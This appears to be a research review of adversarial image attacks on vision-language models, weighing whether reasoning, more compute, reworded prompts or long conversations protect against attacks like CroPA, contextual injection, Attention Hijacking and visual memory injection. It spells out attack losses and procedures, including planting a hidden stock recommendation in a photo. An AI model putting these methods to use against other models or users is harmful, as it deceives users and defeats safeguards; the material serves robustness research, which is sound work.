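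A false alarm also does little harm if the program responds by asking again instead of refusing to answer. It should ask in a new conversation. Xu, Qi and Xu (2024), in *Preemptive Answer "Attacks" on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that language models reasoned significantly worse when they already had an answer before they began. Their experiments used only text, but a model that has just written "The answer is (B)" and then has to justify it would be in the same position. With an open model, the developer can also write the opening words of the reply, such as "The picture shows", so that the model cannot begin with its answer.

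Judging by the table, even a perfect check would leave all three models doing worse than random guessing on A-OKVQA. An attacker who knows about the check can go back to the answer attack or the rationale attack, both of which usually leave a rationale in place. The stronger of the two left MiniGPT4 with 16.06% accuracy, OpenFlamingo with 10.79% and LLaVA with 21.88%. A perfect check would therefore raise the lowest accuracy an attacker can force by 6 to 13 points.

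An attacker could also keep the stop-reasoning attack but change its template so that the answer comes after a short opening sentence. A template such as "The picture shows a street. The answer is (B)." would satisfy both a check for missing text and a fixed opening, while giving the model almost no reasoning to rely on. To catch it, the program would have to judge whether the rationale supports the answer, but in the ImageNet examples the false rationales supported the false answers quite well. No published work seems to have tested either this attack or the check itself with images.

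### Later tests of prompted reasoning

Nobody appears to have repeated the three attacks on newer models that reason only when the prompt asks for it. The closest later test is in *PDA*, which compared its own defence with two reasoning methods. One was chain-of-thought prompting, labelled LLaVA-CoT. The other was self-consistency, in which the model writes several separate rationales and the most common answer is chosen.

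| Method | ImageNet-D under PGD | VQA V2 under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25% | 45% |
| Chain-of-thought | 53% | 51% |
| Self-consistency | 32% | 49% |

The attacks used a budget of 2/255. The paper reruns its attack only against its own defence, so the attacks behind these figures were not adapted to step-by-step reasoning. That should favour reasoning, yet it added only 6 points on VQA V2.

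The 28-point gain on ImageNet-D looks much better and seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' ImageNet result, but it brings accuracy to only 53%, which is barely above guessing if every question offers two objects. As with reworded questions, a different style of reply could stop the attacker from controlling the answer without recovering any visual information. Wang and colleagues' attacker prepared the pictures for the reasoning prompt and still controlled the answer. It is also unclear what the paper ran, since LLaVA-CoT is the name of a separate model trained to reason in stages. If the paper used that model, part of the gain may come from switching models.

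*PDA* attributes the weak results to reasoning that begins only after the perturbation has distorted what the model perceives, so a longer rationale may just elaborate on false evidence. The small gain from self-consistency fits this explanation, because several rationales based on the same distorted picture will tend to share its errors. The explanation also fits the ImageNet-D results, where the variant that took a vote without asking for rationales generally did best of the paper's own variants. The paper suggests that long rationales introduce details that are not in the picture. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) notes that reasoning can also shift a model's attention from the image to the text.

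If the errors come from perception, a second look at the image might help. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of reasoning in which the model first marks the region that matters for the question, then answers from the whole picture and an enlarged crop of that region. The study compared this with direct answers for two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and VisCoT-7B, on four datasets and twelve kinds of image damage, of which eight were ordinary faults such as blur and four were attacks, including PGD.

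Cropping gave higher accuracy than direct answers on damaged pictures in 79 of the 96 comparisons, but its accuracy also fell more in relative terms, by 26.3% on average against 18.6% for direct answers. Xu and colleagues traced most of this fragility to the crops. When damage leads the model to mark the wrong region, the crop gives it the wrong evidence.

The PGD results do not show this extra fragility. Across the eight comparisons, PGD removed an average of 41% of accuracy with cropping and 43% without. On photographs of birds, LLaVA scored 74% with cropping and 54% without under PGD. The gap was nearly as large on clean pictures, at 76% and 58%, so cropping improved the model's accuracy without much changing its vulnerability to the attack.

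Even that conclusion is uncertain, because some of the attacks barely worked. LLaVA's accuracy when answering directly about birds rose from 58% to 66% under the CW attack, which had full access to the model and should have lowered it. The attacks also did not target the crop. An attacker who planned for this defence could try to make the model mark an irrelevant part of the picture, much as the stop-reasoning attack makes it skip the rationale.

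A few recent models reason without writing out the steps, and can zoom in on or highlight parts of a picture as they do so. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) gives one example in which a nearly invisible perturbation led such a model to a wrong answer, and neither zooming in nor highlighting recovered the evidence it needed. This example shows that these operations can fail, but not how often they do.

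Re-examining the image may work better when models other than the attacked one do it. *ORCA* (2025) describes a system that reasons in a loop, querying several small vision models and comparing their answers before giving its own. On images attacked with Zhao and colleagues' black-box method, the system reduced the share of descriptions containing invented content from 78% to 40% for MiniGPT-4 and from 30% to 10% for Qwen-VL-Chat. The extra models probably account for much of the improvement, since the attacker did not design the images to fool them.

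Attacks on the reasoning itself have also spread to robots. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements, cites the TRAP attack, which uses an adversarial patch to hijack such a model's step-by-step reasoning. A patch is a printed or pasted pattern that covers part of the scene. It can be plainly visible, so the attacker doesn't have to limit how much each pixel changes.

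## Do models trained to reason at length resist perturbed images better?

MiniGPT4 and OpenFlamingo, two of the models that Wang and colleagues attacked, reasoned step by step only because the prompt told them to. Developers have since trained models to reason before every answer. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two ways of doing this. One is to fine-tune a model on long worked solutions, and the other is reinforcement learning, which typically rewards rationales that end in a correct answer. A model trained like this may learn to check its own steps and abandon a bad line of thought, so it might also notice that it has misread a picture, but tests so far give little sign of this. In models without a specially protected image encoder, more reasoning has raised accuracy on attacked pictures by at most about seven percentage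 points, and sometimes not at all.

### Spending more computation on an answer

A model generates tokens one at a time, so a longer rationale takes more computation. Some models let users turn reasoning on or off, as with the "thinking" and "non-thinking" modes described in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025). Others offer several levels of reasoning effort. Researchers who want finer control use budget forcing, which makes the model write a fixed number of reasoning tokens before it answers.

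If the model has a separate image encoder, neither longer reasoning nor a better prompt can repair features damaged by the perturbation. The model gets new features only if it can crop or enlarge the image and encode it again.

### OpenAI's image experiment

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-v, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 that accepts images. The model classified three sets of pictures at different levels of computation. The first, Attack-Bard, contains 200 pictures perturbed with a budget of 16/255, the second contains the clean originals, and the third, ImageNet-A, contains unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The prompt included the possible labels, and any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker.

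Accuracy generally rose with computation on all three sets. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate on Attack-Bard fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of computation shown, a difference of 14 of the 200 pictures. In many of OpenAI's text experiments, by contrast, the success rate fell towards zero.

Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-v on images that another group had made to fool Bard, Google's 2023 chatbot. That group computed the perturbations on public models, and the images also fooled OpenAI's older GPT-4V 45% of the time. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that the attack was not adapted to o1-v, and they leave stronger image attacks to future research. Their experiment therefore measures how o1-v handles an older attack aimed at another model. The image tests, unlike the text tests, also used special prompting, so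 reasoning may not account for all of o1-v's accuracy.

### Did the reasoning undo the attack?

A model that reasons at length can score higher on attacked images even if its reasoning does nothing to counter the attack. It may be better at telling one kind of beetle from another, which also helps with attacked images it can still make out. This differs from recovering from a misreading, where the model first mistakes the beetle for a flower and then corrects itself. A high score may also reflect a badly suited attack, because an image made to fool one model may barely affect another.

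McDonald and colleagues' results can separate these effects, at least roughly, unlike Zaremba and colleagues'. They tested five models that do not reason by default on Attack-Bard and its clean originals, with and without asking for step-by-step reasoning. Two of the models, FARE-LLaVA and Delta2-LLaVA, have encoders that their developers hardened by training them on attacked images. The LLaVA models chose among 30 labels and the two larger models among 1,000.

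| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

If reasoning helped models recover from the attack, it should improve accuracy more on attacked pictures than on clean ones. The gain on attacked pictures never exceeded the gain on clean ones by more than half a point, or one picture. In the three models without hardened encoders, reasoning helped less on attacked pictures than on clean ones.

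McDonald and colleagues explain this with their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, under which extra computation helps more when the model's training data resembles the parts of the attacked data. A simpler account fits this table almost as well. If the attack leaves a share s of the pictures readable and makes the rest unreadable, reasoning that raises clean accuracy by g points should raise accuracy on attacked pictures by s × g. For LLaVA-1.5, s is 38.0/69.5, or 0.55, and g is 12.5, which predicts a gain of 6.8 points. The actual gain was 6.5 points. For the other four models, the prediction is within three points of the actual gain. Qwen2.5-VL exceeded its prediction by the most, gaining 5.0 points instead of 2.4, a difference of about five pictures.

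McDonald and colleagues' statement that only the hardened models benefited significantly also depends on their strict 1% threshold. The gains on attacked pictures had p-values of 0.042 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.013 for Qwen2.5-VL, so both would be significant at the usual 5% level.

They then tested InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason, using budget forcing and averaging the results of 30 runs. Thousands of reasoning tokens per image brought significant gains on Attack-Bard only after they had hardened the model's image encoder. As in OpenAI's test, the attack was not adapted to the model or its reasoning.

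### Newer models, newer pictures

Attack-Bard dates from 2023, and later attacks transfer better between models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) compared reasoning models, including o1 and the thinking versions of Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning models were equally robust or less so. The paper suggests that the models in each pair have similar vision components and that the reasoning happens only in text.

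In the most recent test of this kind, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues altered photographs within a limit of 16/255 until three public CLIP models matched them to a different target scene. They then asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to describe the altered pictures at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra-high. An attack counted as successful if an automatic judge found the description similar enough to the same model's description of the target.

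More reasoning effort did not consistently lower the attack's success rate. On GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort. The round percentages suggest a sample of about 100 pictures, so this difference could be chance and does not establish that reasoning does harm. But there is no sign of steady protection, even though the attackers never queried either model while making the pictures and did nothing to counter the models' reasoning.

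A description also gives the model little to reason about, so a task with more steps might produce a different result. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for testing models that act in the physical world, ran Qwen3.5-9B on 400 cases with reasoning set to off, medium and high. Of two visual attacks, CoA succeeded 53.1% of the time without reasoning and 53.4% with high reasoning, while FOA succeeded 47.2% and 48.3% of the time. The images stayed the same at every setting, so the attacker did not adapt to the reasoning. Replies averaged 1,958 tokens at medium and 2,080 at high, so the test in effect compares some reasoning with none.

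A third attack in that test, PhysPatch, scored exactly 25.4% at all three settings. In a related test, the model made mistakes in about 31% of cases without any attack, so PhysPatch apparently never worked on this model, and its score is not evidence about the effect of reasoning. By contrast, attacks that inject instructions for the model to follow scored about 67% with reasoning on, up from 54.6%.

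### Does a second look at the picture help?

Some models can obtain new visual features while they reason. OpenAI's o3 popularised "thinking with images", in which a model crops and enlarges parts of the picture, according to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026). A closer view might help the model correct a mistake, for example by showing legs on an insect it had taken for a flower.

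*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested o3 with an attack called M-Attack-V2 and found that visual reasoning added little robustness. In some replies, o3 noticed suspicious artefacts in the picture but still gave the answer the attacker wanted. The artefacts, like a warning in the prompt, did not reveal what the original picture showed.

The way attackers prepare these images may be part of the reason. M-Attack-V2 and the method from Nie and colleagues both optimise the perturbation over many random crops so that it transfers better to unfamiliar models. A perturbation that works on random crops will probably also survive when a model crops the image itself, even though the attacks were not designed to defeat models that crop.

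The crops may also matter less than they seem to. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* cites several studies in which most of the improvement from training models to use visual tools came from the models' own ability, not from the images the tools returned. Crops can mislead models as well. Xu and colleagues found that damaged pictures led models to mark the wrong region, so they proposed having a separate object detector, Grounding DINO, choose the regions instead, but this gives an attacker a second model to fool.

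### When reasoning builds on a mistake

McDonald and colleagues tested what extra reasoning can do after a model misreads an image. One model described an attacked picture, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which saw only the description, chose a label with little or much reasoning. LLaVA-1.5 described a picture of an American coot, a black water bird, as a colourful abstract representation of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" at both levels of reasoning. Delta2-LLaVA, which has a hardened encoder, described a black bird that might be a duck. Given that description, Claude chose "redshank", another bird, with little reasoning and "American coot" with more.

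When LLaVA-1.5 wrote the descriptions, more reasoning by Claude did not improve results over the whole set. This test is harsher than one with a real multimodal model, because Claude had only a sentence to work from, while a multimodal model can consult the visual features again. But if those features are damaged, consulting them may just give the model more support for its mistake. InternVL's rationale for an attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, mentioned the snout four times, stated that it was absent and ended in a wrong answer. With the hardened encoder, the rationale noted the snout 28 times.

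In one example from Nie and colleagues, reasoning seems to have caused the error. GPT-5.5 resisted the perturbed image when it answered directly, but described the attacker's target scene when it reasoned at high effort. A single pair of replies is weak evidence that reasoning was the cause, because a model's replies vary from one to the next. It does show that a model can answer correctly when it responds directly and still be wrong when it reasons.

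Similar errors occur without any attack. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) examined how models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to visual illusions and anomalies, and traced most types of error to an initial misperception that the models then used as a premise. Some rationales kept repeating "wait" and "but" without settling what was in the picture. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that eight reasoning models hallucinated more visual content than the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from, across five sets of perception tasks.

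Errors can come from reasoning as well as perception. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) attributes about 16% of 200 manually checked cases of invented content to perception, 20% to reasoning that drifted off course and 10% to both. An attack on the image presumably raises the share that begins with perception.

In these studies, false rationales and false answers occur together, as they did in Wang and colleagues' counts. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* provides evidence that the rationale itself can cause the error, because it altered only the text. Giving open reasoning models a misleading caption or an incorrect rationale substantially lowered their robustness. Closed models failed in similar ways but much less often. If an attacked picture makes a model write a false first sentence, that sentence could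 then cause a wrong answer in the same way.

Zaremba and colleagues compared replies at the same requested level of effort and found that attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in the typical case, at every level except the lowest. They suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. But difficult cases may cause both the long reasoning and the failure, so cutting the reasoning short would not necessarily help.

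Agents that act on what they see have more chances to compound an error. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which barely visible changes to less than 5% of a web page's pixels misled browsing agents 67% of the time. In some configurations, the attack succeeded more often when the agent reviewed its own actions or searched through several possible sequences of actions.

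Extra reasoning creates a further risk if outsiders can read it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that open language models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also became more robust with a larger reasoning budget. But when outsiders could read the intermediate steps, more computation consistently made the models less robust. This result is for language models, and whether it applies to attacked images is an open question.

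### The nearest thing to an adaptive test

No published study appears to have computed an image perturbation through the long written reasoning of a current multimodal model. McDonald and colleagues ran white-box attacks, but on LLaVA models that answered in one word. They added computation by repeating a sentence in the prompt up to five times. In one version, the question asked for the shape of a football, the repeated sentence said the ball was round, and the prompt told the model to trust the text over the picture, so the model could have answered without using the image. Even so, PGD with a budget of 16/255 needed an average of only 7.0 steps to make LLaVA-1.5 give the attacker's answer with five repetitions, compared with 5.7 with none.

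*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* comes closer to answering this question. It describes white-box PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255 on LVR, Monet and SkiLa, three models trained to reason in internal vectors instead of words. All three derive from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reasons in words and served as the comparison. The table gives accuracy on clean and attacked images from three benchmarks.

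| Model | V*, clean | V*, attacked | MMVP, clean | MMVP, attacked | MMStar, clean | MMStar, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.0% | 8.7% | 72.7% | 10.9% | 56.0% | 18.3% |
| LVR | 72.0% | 0.3% | 70.7% | 3.3% | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Monet | 70.0% | 3.3% | 68.7% | 3.8% | 59.0% | 8.7% |
| SkiLa | 73.0% | 6.3% | 68.7% | 1.8% | 55.0% | 5.0% |

The reasoning models were more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL on clean V* pictures but less accurate on every set of attacked pictures. The attacker raised the probability of a chosen wrong answer immediately after the question, before the reasoning began, and continued until the model's final answer was wrong. The attack was therefore adapted to the model and the question, but it did not target the reasoning.

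The internal reasoning vectors changed little under attack, and replacing them with zeros had a negligible effect on accuracy. The reasoning in these models contributes almost nothing to the answer, so the result cannot show whether a long written rationale would resist the same attack.

*SafeMed-R1* (2025), by contrast, found that a reasoning model resisted attack better. It compared "Think" and "Instruct" versions of Qwen3-VL-4B on medical images after training both against attacks. The Think version did worse on clean images but better under PGD, which lowered its accuracy only from 91.47% to 84.45%. The attack may have been mild, since Qwen3-VL-4B without any medical training still scored 59.5% under PGD, compared with 78% on clean images. Because both versions were trained against attacks, it is also hard to tell how much reasoning would protect a model on its own. Another specialised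 model, *Robust-R1* (2025), learned to reason about how a picture has been degraded. This might help with visible noise or blur, but it is not clear how it would help with a perturbation that looks like a different object.

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* includes adaptive attacks and measures how a perturbation grows as it passes through a model's reasoning, but it studies robot-control models. Zaremba and colleagues' work on text suggests how to run the missing experiment on multimodal assistants. They sampled the model's reasoning, then used gradients to adjust vectors in the prompt to make that reasoning, followed by the attacker's answer, more likely. An attacker with an open multimodal model could adjust pixels the same way, refreshing the reasoning periodically as Wang and colleagues did. In the text experiment, longer reasoning still helped the defender on nearly all tasks, although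 an attacker who controlled enough vectors remained quite effective. Small pixel changes give the attacker less freedom than unrestricted vectors do, so the text result may not carry over to images.

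## Can one perturbed image mislead a model whatever it is asked?

Rewording a prompt protected LLaVA mainly because the attacker had made the image for a different prompt. Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed most of that protection by remaking their attacks for the new wording. A defender could choose a new wording for every request so that the attacker can't prepare for it, but an attacker can respond by making one image that works under many prompts. Researchers have done this on open models, with success rates above 90% for some kinds of question. The results are weaker for captions, for small perturbation budgets and for models whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

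### Averaging over prompts

An attacker who does not know the prompt can collect k plausible ones, p₁ to pₖ, and look for a single perturbation that works with all of them. Luo and colleagues add up the losses for the separate prompts, which gives the same solution as averaging them:

minimise (1/k) Σ L(f(x + δ, pᵢ), T), subject to |δ| ≤ ε.

As before, T is the target text. In practice, the attacker picks one of the prompts at random for each step of PGD, so that over hundreds of steps the changes to the image help the attack across the whole set of prompts.

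If the defender also picks the wording at random, the attacker's success rate is the average of the picture's success rates under the wordings in the defender's pool. Suppose the pool has three prompts, and an attacker who knew the prompt in advance could always fool the model. If the best single picture works under two of the three, random choice prevents the attack on one request in three, but it prevents none if the picture works under all three. A larger pool helps only if it adds wordings under which the picture fails.

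Plain averaging over prompts works fairly well, but adding more prompts soon stops helping. Luo and colleagues tried to make OpenFlamingo-9B answer "unknown" to everything. Images made with one prompt succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 62% for ten prompts and 60% for 100.

### How CroPA works

Luo and colleagues' Cross-Prompt Attack, or CroPA, makes each prompt harder to overcome instead of adding more prompts. CroPA changes the picture to make the target text more likely, and changes the prompt's word vectors, or embeddings, to make it less likely. With η for the change to the embeddings, the attacker solves

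min over δ, max over η of L(f(x + δ, p + η), T), subject to |δ| ≤ ε.

The procedure repeats four steps, usually for more than a thousand rounds:

1. Pick one of the attacker's prompts at random.
2. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that makes "unknown" more probable.
3. Once every N rounds, move the prompt's embeddings in the direction that makes "unknown" less probable, and keep the altered version for the next time this prompt comes up.
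4. Pull back any pixel value that has left the perturbation budget.

The attacker cannot alter the user's prompt, so CroPA discards the changed prompt embeddings at the end and keeps only the image. An image that still produces "unknown" when the embeddings are changed to counteract it should also work when the prompt is worded differently in ordinary ways.

When Luo and colleagues converted the altered embeddings back to the nearest words, they got the original prompts. The resistance had come from points between real words, which an attacker could not reach by writing more prompts. Bai and colleagues provide separate evidence that altering the embeddings matters. Their attack on private questions includes a similar step, and removing it lowered the success rate on those questions from 80.6% to 65.0%.

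### Results on short prompts

The table gives the share of OpenFlamingo's replies that were exactly "unknown" at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Luo and colleagues used ten prompts for both averaging and CroPA.

| Task | One prompt | Averaging | CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the particular picture | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| General questions | 24% | 67% | 92% |
| Naming the main subject | 21% | 64% | 70% |
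| Captioning | 5% | 31% | 34% |
| Overall | 22% | 62% | 74% |

Rewording a direct question offers almost no protection against CroPA. The attack succeeds much less often on caption requests, although its success depends heavily on the target text. With "metaphor" as the target, it succeeded on 62% of caption requests and 87% of all requests, compared with 17% and 55% for "not sure". Luo and colleagues found no link between a target's success and its meaning, length or frequency. Caption requests gave less protection on BLIP-2, where CroPA made the model answer "unknown" to 84% of them and 86% of all requests.

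A smaller budget weakens the attack considerably. At 8/255, CroPA's overall success on OpenFlamingo fell to 45%, and its success on captions fell to 3%. This may help explain why the adaptive attacks on *PDA*, which averaged over paraphrases with a budget of only 2/255, did so little damage. Averaging over prompts is harder than attacking one prompt, and it may need a larger budget.

These figures do not measure how many answers stay correct, because a reply can be wrong without being "unknown". In an untargeted version of the test, pictures made with a single prompt changed 61% of replies, compared with 74% for CroPA with ten prompts. Some of those changes would have been harmless differences in wording, so single-prompt pictures probably damage between 22% and 61% of replies.

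The test prompts were also very simple, such as "Are there any balloons in the image?", "Offer a one-word identifier for this picture" and "Provide a brief caption for this image." None is longer than two sentences, and none includes an instruction to reason first, a description of the object or a warning about tampering.

Luo and colleagues tested one larger change, putting two example images before the request. OpenFlamingo accepts such examples as a guide to the task. The attacker had not used any when making the perturbed images, yet CroPA's overall success rate fell only from 74% to 70%.

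### The 2025 reproduction

In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments with the original code and obtained similar results. On OpenFlamingo, with "unknown" as the target, CroPA succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 61% for averaging over prompts and 29% for using a single prompt.

The example images had a larger effect in the reproduction, lowering CroPA's success from 77% to 66%. Nearly all of the loss came from captioning, where success fell from 42% to 3%, compared with a fall from 34% to 26% in the original study. In both studies, example images did little to protect answers to direct questions. The reproduction suggests that a couple of examples could be a strong defence for captioning against a picture made without them. However, an attacker could include examples while making the picture, which was not tested in either study.

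Mittal and colleagues also improved CroPA by replacing the random noise it started from. They had an image generator draw a picture of the target text, then altered the original photograph so that the vision encoder's output moved towards its output for the drawing. CroPA then started from this altered photograph.

They report large gains on BLIP-2, but the comparison is flawed for two of the five target texts, where the baseline figures labelled BLIP-2 are identical to those for OpenFlamingo. For the other three, the new starting point raised overall success by 6 to 8 percentage points and success on captions by about 15 to 25 points. Captions may therefore be less resistant than the original results suggest.

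### Planting the wrong answer in the context

*Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacked pictures often keep some of their original meaning. When the target was "poison", a picture of a horse perturbed with CroPA led BLIP-2 to reply that "the horse is eating the poison". The paper's contextual injection attack tries to replace the original meaning before the model starts its answer.

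The idea for the attack came from a test in which Yang and colleagues left the pictures unaltered and put a false sentence, such as one stating that the image showed a dog, before each request. BLIP-2 then gave the false answer 74% of the time when that answer was "dog", but only 11% of the time when it was "unknown". The attack tries to produce a similar effect by changing only pixels.

A language model predicts a next token at every position in its input, including the positions taken up by the image and the prompt. Contextual injection uses these predictions in a loss with three parts:

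L = 0.36 L_image + 0.24 L_text + 0.40 L_output.

L_image falls as the predictions at the image positions move towards "dog". L_text falls as the predictions at the prompt positions move towards a sentence such as "This image shows a dog", and L_output falls as the reply moves towards such a sentence. The attack worked best with all three parts. On BLIP-2 it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 49% without L_text and 45% without L_image.

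Yang and colleagues used Luo and colleagues' prompts, 21 target words and a budget of 16/255.

| Model | One prompt | Averaging | CroPA | Contextual injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 37.0% | 47.1% | 67.5% | 83.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 28.3% | 38.6% | 40.5% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.9% | 26.3% | 33.9% | 59.1% |

LLaVA, which many of the prompt-defence experiments use, was the hardest of the three models to attack. Contextual injection's success rate also fell less than CroPA's when the perturbation budget was reduced. It succeeded 74.5% of the time on BLIP-2 at a budget of 8/255.

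Mittal and colleagues ranked the two attacks in the opposite order. With "bomb" as the target on BLIP-2, they measured 84% for CroPA and 42% for contextual injection, whereas Yang and colleagues had measured 71% and 94%. Different scoring may explain part of the gap. Mittal and colleagues required the reply to match the target text exactly, but contextual injection pushes the model towards whole sentences, and Yang and colleagues present "A dog in this image" as a successful reply. It is unclear which attack is stronger until someone compares them under the same rule. Both do far better than an image made for one prompt, which is enough to undermine a defence that relies on rewording.

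### Reworded instructions for driving models

The best evidence in favour of rewording comes from research on driving. *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ADvLM, an attack on models that answer questions about road scenes or control a vehicle. A driver might say "turn left ahead" or "turn left at the intersection", so ADvLM uses GPT-4V to write several versions of each instruction and makes one perturbation for all of them. The perturbation budget was 0.1, or about 26/255.

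The researchers then tested DriveLM, a driving model, with one, three or five wordings of each question and averaged the scores, which combine accuracy with answer quality.

| Wordings per question | Score without attack | Drop under PGD | Drop under ADvLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 56.55 | 14.06 | 16.97 |
| Three | 56.79 | 7.65 | 12.01 |
| Five | 57.16 | 1.67 | 6.62 |

(The paper prints a drop of 11.01 for ADvLM with three wordings, but its own scores give 12.01.)

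With five wordings, ordinary PGD lost almost all its effect, and ADvLM, which was designed to handle rewording, lost more than half. Taken at face value, this means varied wording gives some protection even against an attacker who expects it.

However, if the five wordings include the earlier three, the averages imply that DriveLM scored about 65 on the two new ones under PGD, roughly 7 points higher than without an attack. ADvLM would also have raised the score on those two slightly. An attack is unlikely to improve a model's answers this much, so either the two tests probably used different wordings or the scores are very noisy. In both cases, the steady decline in the table does not show that each extra wording adds protection.

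ADvLM also made a real vehicle leave its route in 7 of 10 runs, while the vehicle never left its route without the attack. The instruction was always "go straight", so this trial did not test whether the attack still works when the instruction is reworded. The researchers added the perturbation directly to the camera's data, which an attacker on the roadside could not do.

### Making the model attend to the picture

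More recent attacks also aim to work when the attacker doesn't know the question. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, report that their attack does about as well on unknown questions as other attacks do on known ones. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) shows single images that change a model's caption, its labels for parts of the scene and where it locates objects, in a consistent way. Encoder-only attacks can miss what the user asks about. In one case that Mei and colleagues show, the model could still name the brand of a monitor after their attack.

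In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why some perturbed images still mislead a model when the question changes and others do not. They compared how much attention the model paid to the image and to the text while writing its reply. When an image still worked under a new question, the reply drew mostly on the image, as it had while the attacker was making the perturbation. When an image failed, this pattern no longer held.

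They therefore added a term to the loss that penalises the picture for getting too little attention. For each word of the target reply, and in each part of the language model they select, the term is

max(0, r − A_image / A_text)².

A_image is the average attention to an image token, and A_text is the average attention to a text token. The penalty is zero when A_image is at least r times A_text. The table shows the share of replies that matched the attacker's target, such as a refusal to help. "Unrelated" questions had nothing to do with the image.

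| Model and attack | Same question | Similar questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, PGD | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5, PGD | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| InternVL-2.5, Attention Hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, PGD | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Attention Hijacking | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |

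The effect of rewording is clearest on InternVL-2.5, where switching to a similar question cut the success rate of ordinary PGD from 93% to 34% but made almost no difference to Attention Hijacking. Testing only against PGD would therefore make rewording look like a stronger defence than it is.

The penalty compares averages per token, so a long prompt might still weaken the attack. Suppose an image takes up 500 tokens and each gets as much attention as a text token. With a 20-token question, the image receives 96% of the total attention given to image and text. With 2,000 tokens of text, it receives 20%. This is a reason to test long prompts, but attention is only a rough guide to influence, so they may not work.

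### Long conversations

Schlarmann and Hein (2026) tested much longer contexts in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*. In their scenario, an attacker posts an altered photograph online, and a user uploads it to an assistant. The assistant behaves normally until the user raises a topic the attacker has chosen. For example, if the user asks which stock to buy, the assistant recommends GameStop.

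The image stays in the model's context throughout the conversation, so it can affect replies after the user has stopped discussing it. The attacker uses APGD to raise the likelihood of both a normal answer to the first question and the planted answer to the later one. Because the attacker doesn't know how long the conversation will be, they keep varying the number of turns between the two questions, up to a total of eight.

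Schlarmann and Hein tested the attack on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 with a budget of 8/255. The planted message still appeared after more than 25 unrelated turns, three times as many as the attacker had prepared for. The attack also worked when they reworded both questions, and in conversations on subjects the attacker had not used, such as planning a holiday. They counted an attempt as successful only if the planted message had not appeared in any earlier reply.

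Length alone is therefore not a reliable defence. But the added text in these conversations was unrelated to the planted answer. The first reply, which stayed in the context, correctly described the photograph or named the landmark in it, and nothing in such a reply could contradict advice about stocks. A correct description might still help when the user asks about the picture itself, because it then conflicts with the attacker's answer.

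### Reasoning and split questions

CroPA works on short questions, but that does not show it would also defeat step-by-step reasoning. It makes "unknown" the model's entire reply, whereas a model told to reason normally begins by describing the picture. The attack would have to suppress that description, much as the stop-reasoning attack of Wang, Han and colleagues does. They made each picture for the user's prompt, so they did not show that one picture can stop the reasoning under many different prompts. An attacker could try to make such a picture by adding requests for reasoning to the set p₁ to pₖ.

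Split questions pose a different problem for the attacker, who needs an image whose effect depends on the question. Contextual injection can make BLIP-2 answer "yes" to 89% of prompts or "no" to 94% of them. But query decomposition ranks the candidate objects by confidence, so the right one may still come first even if the image produces "yes" every time.

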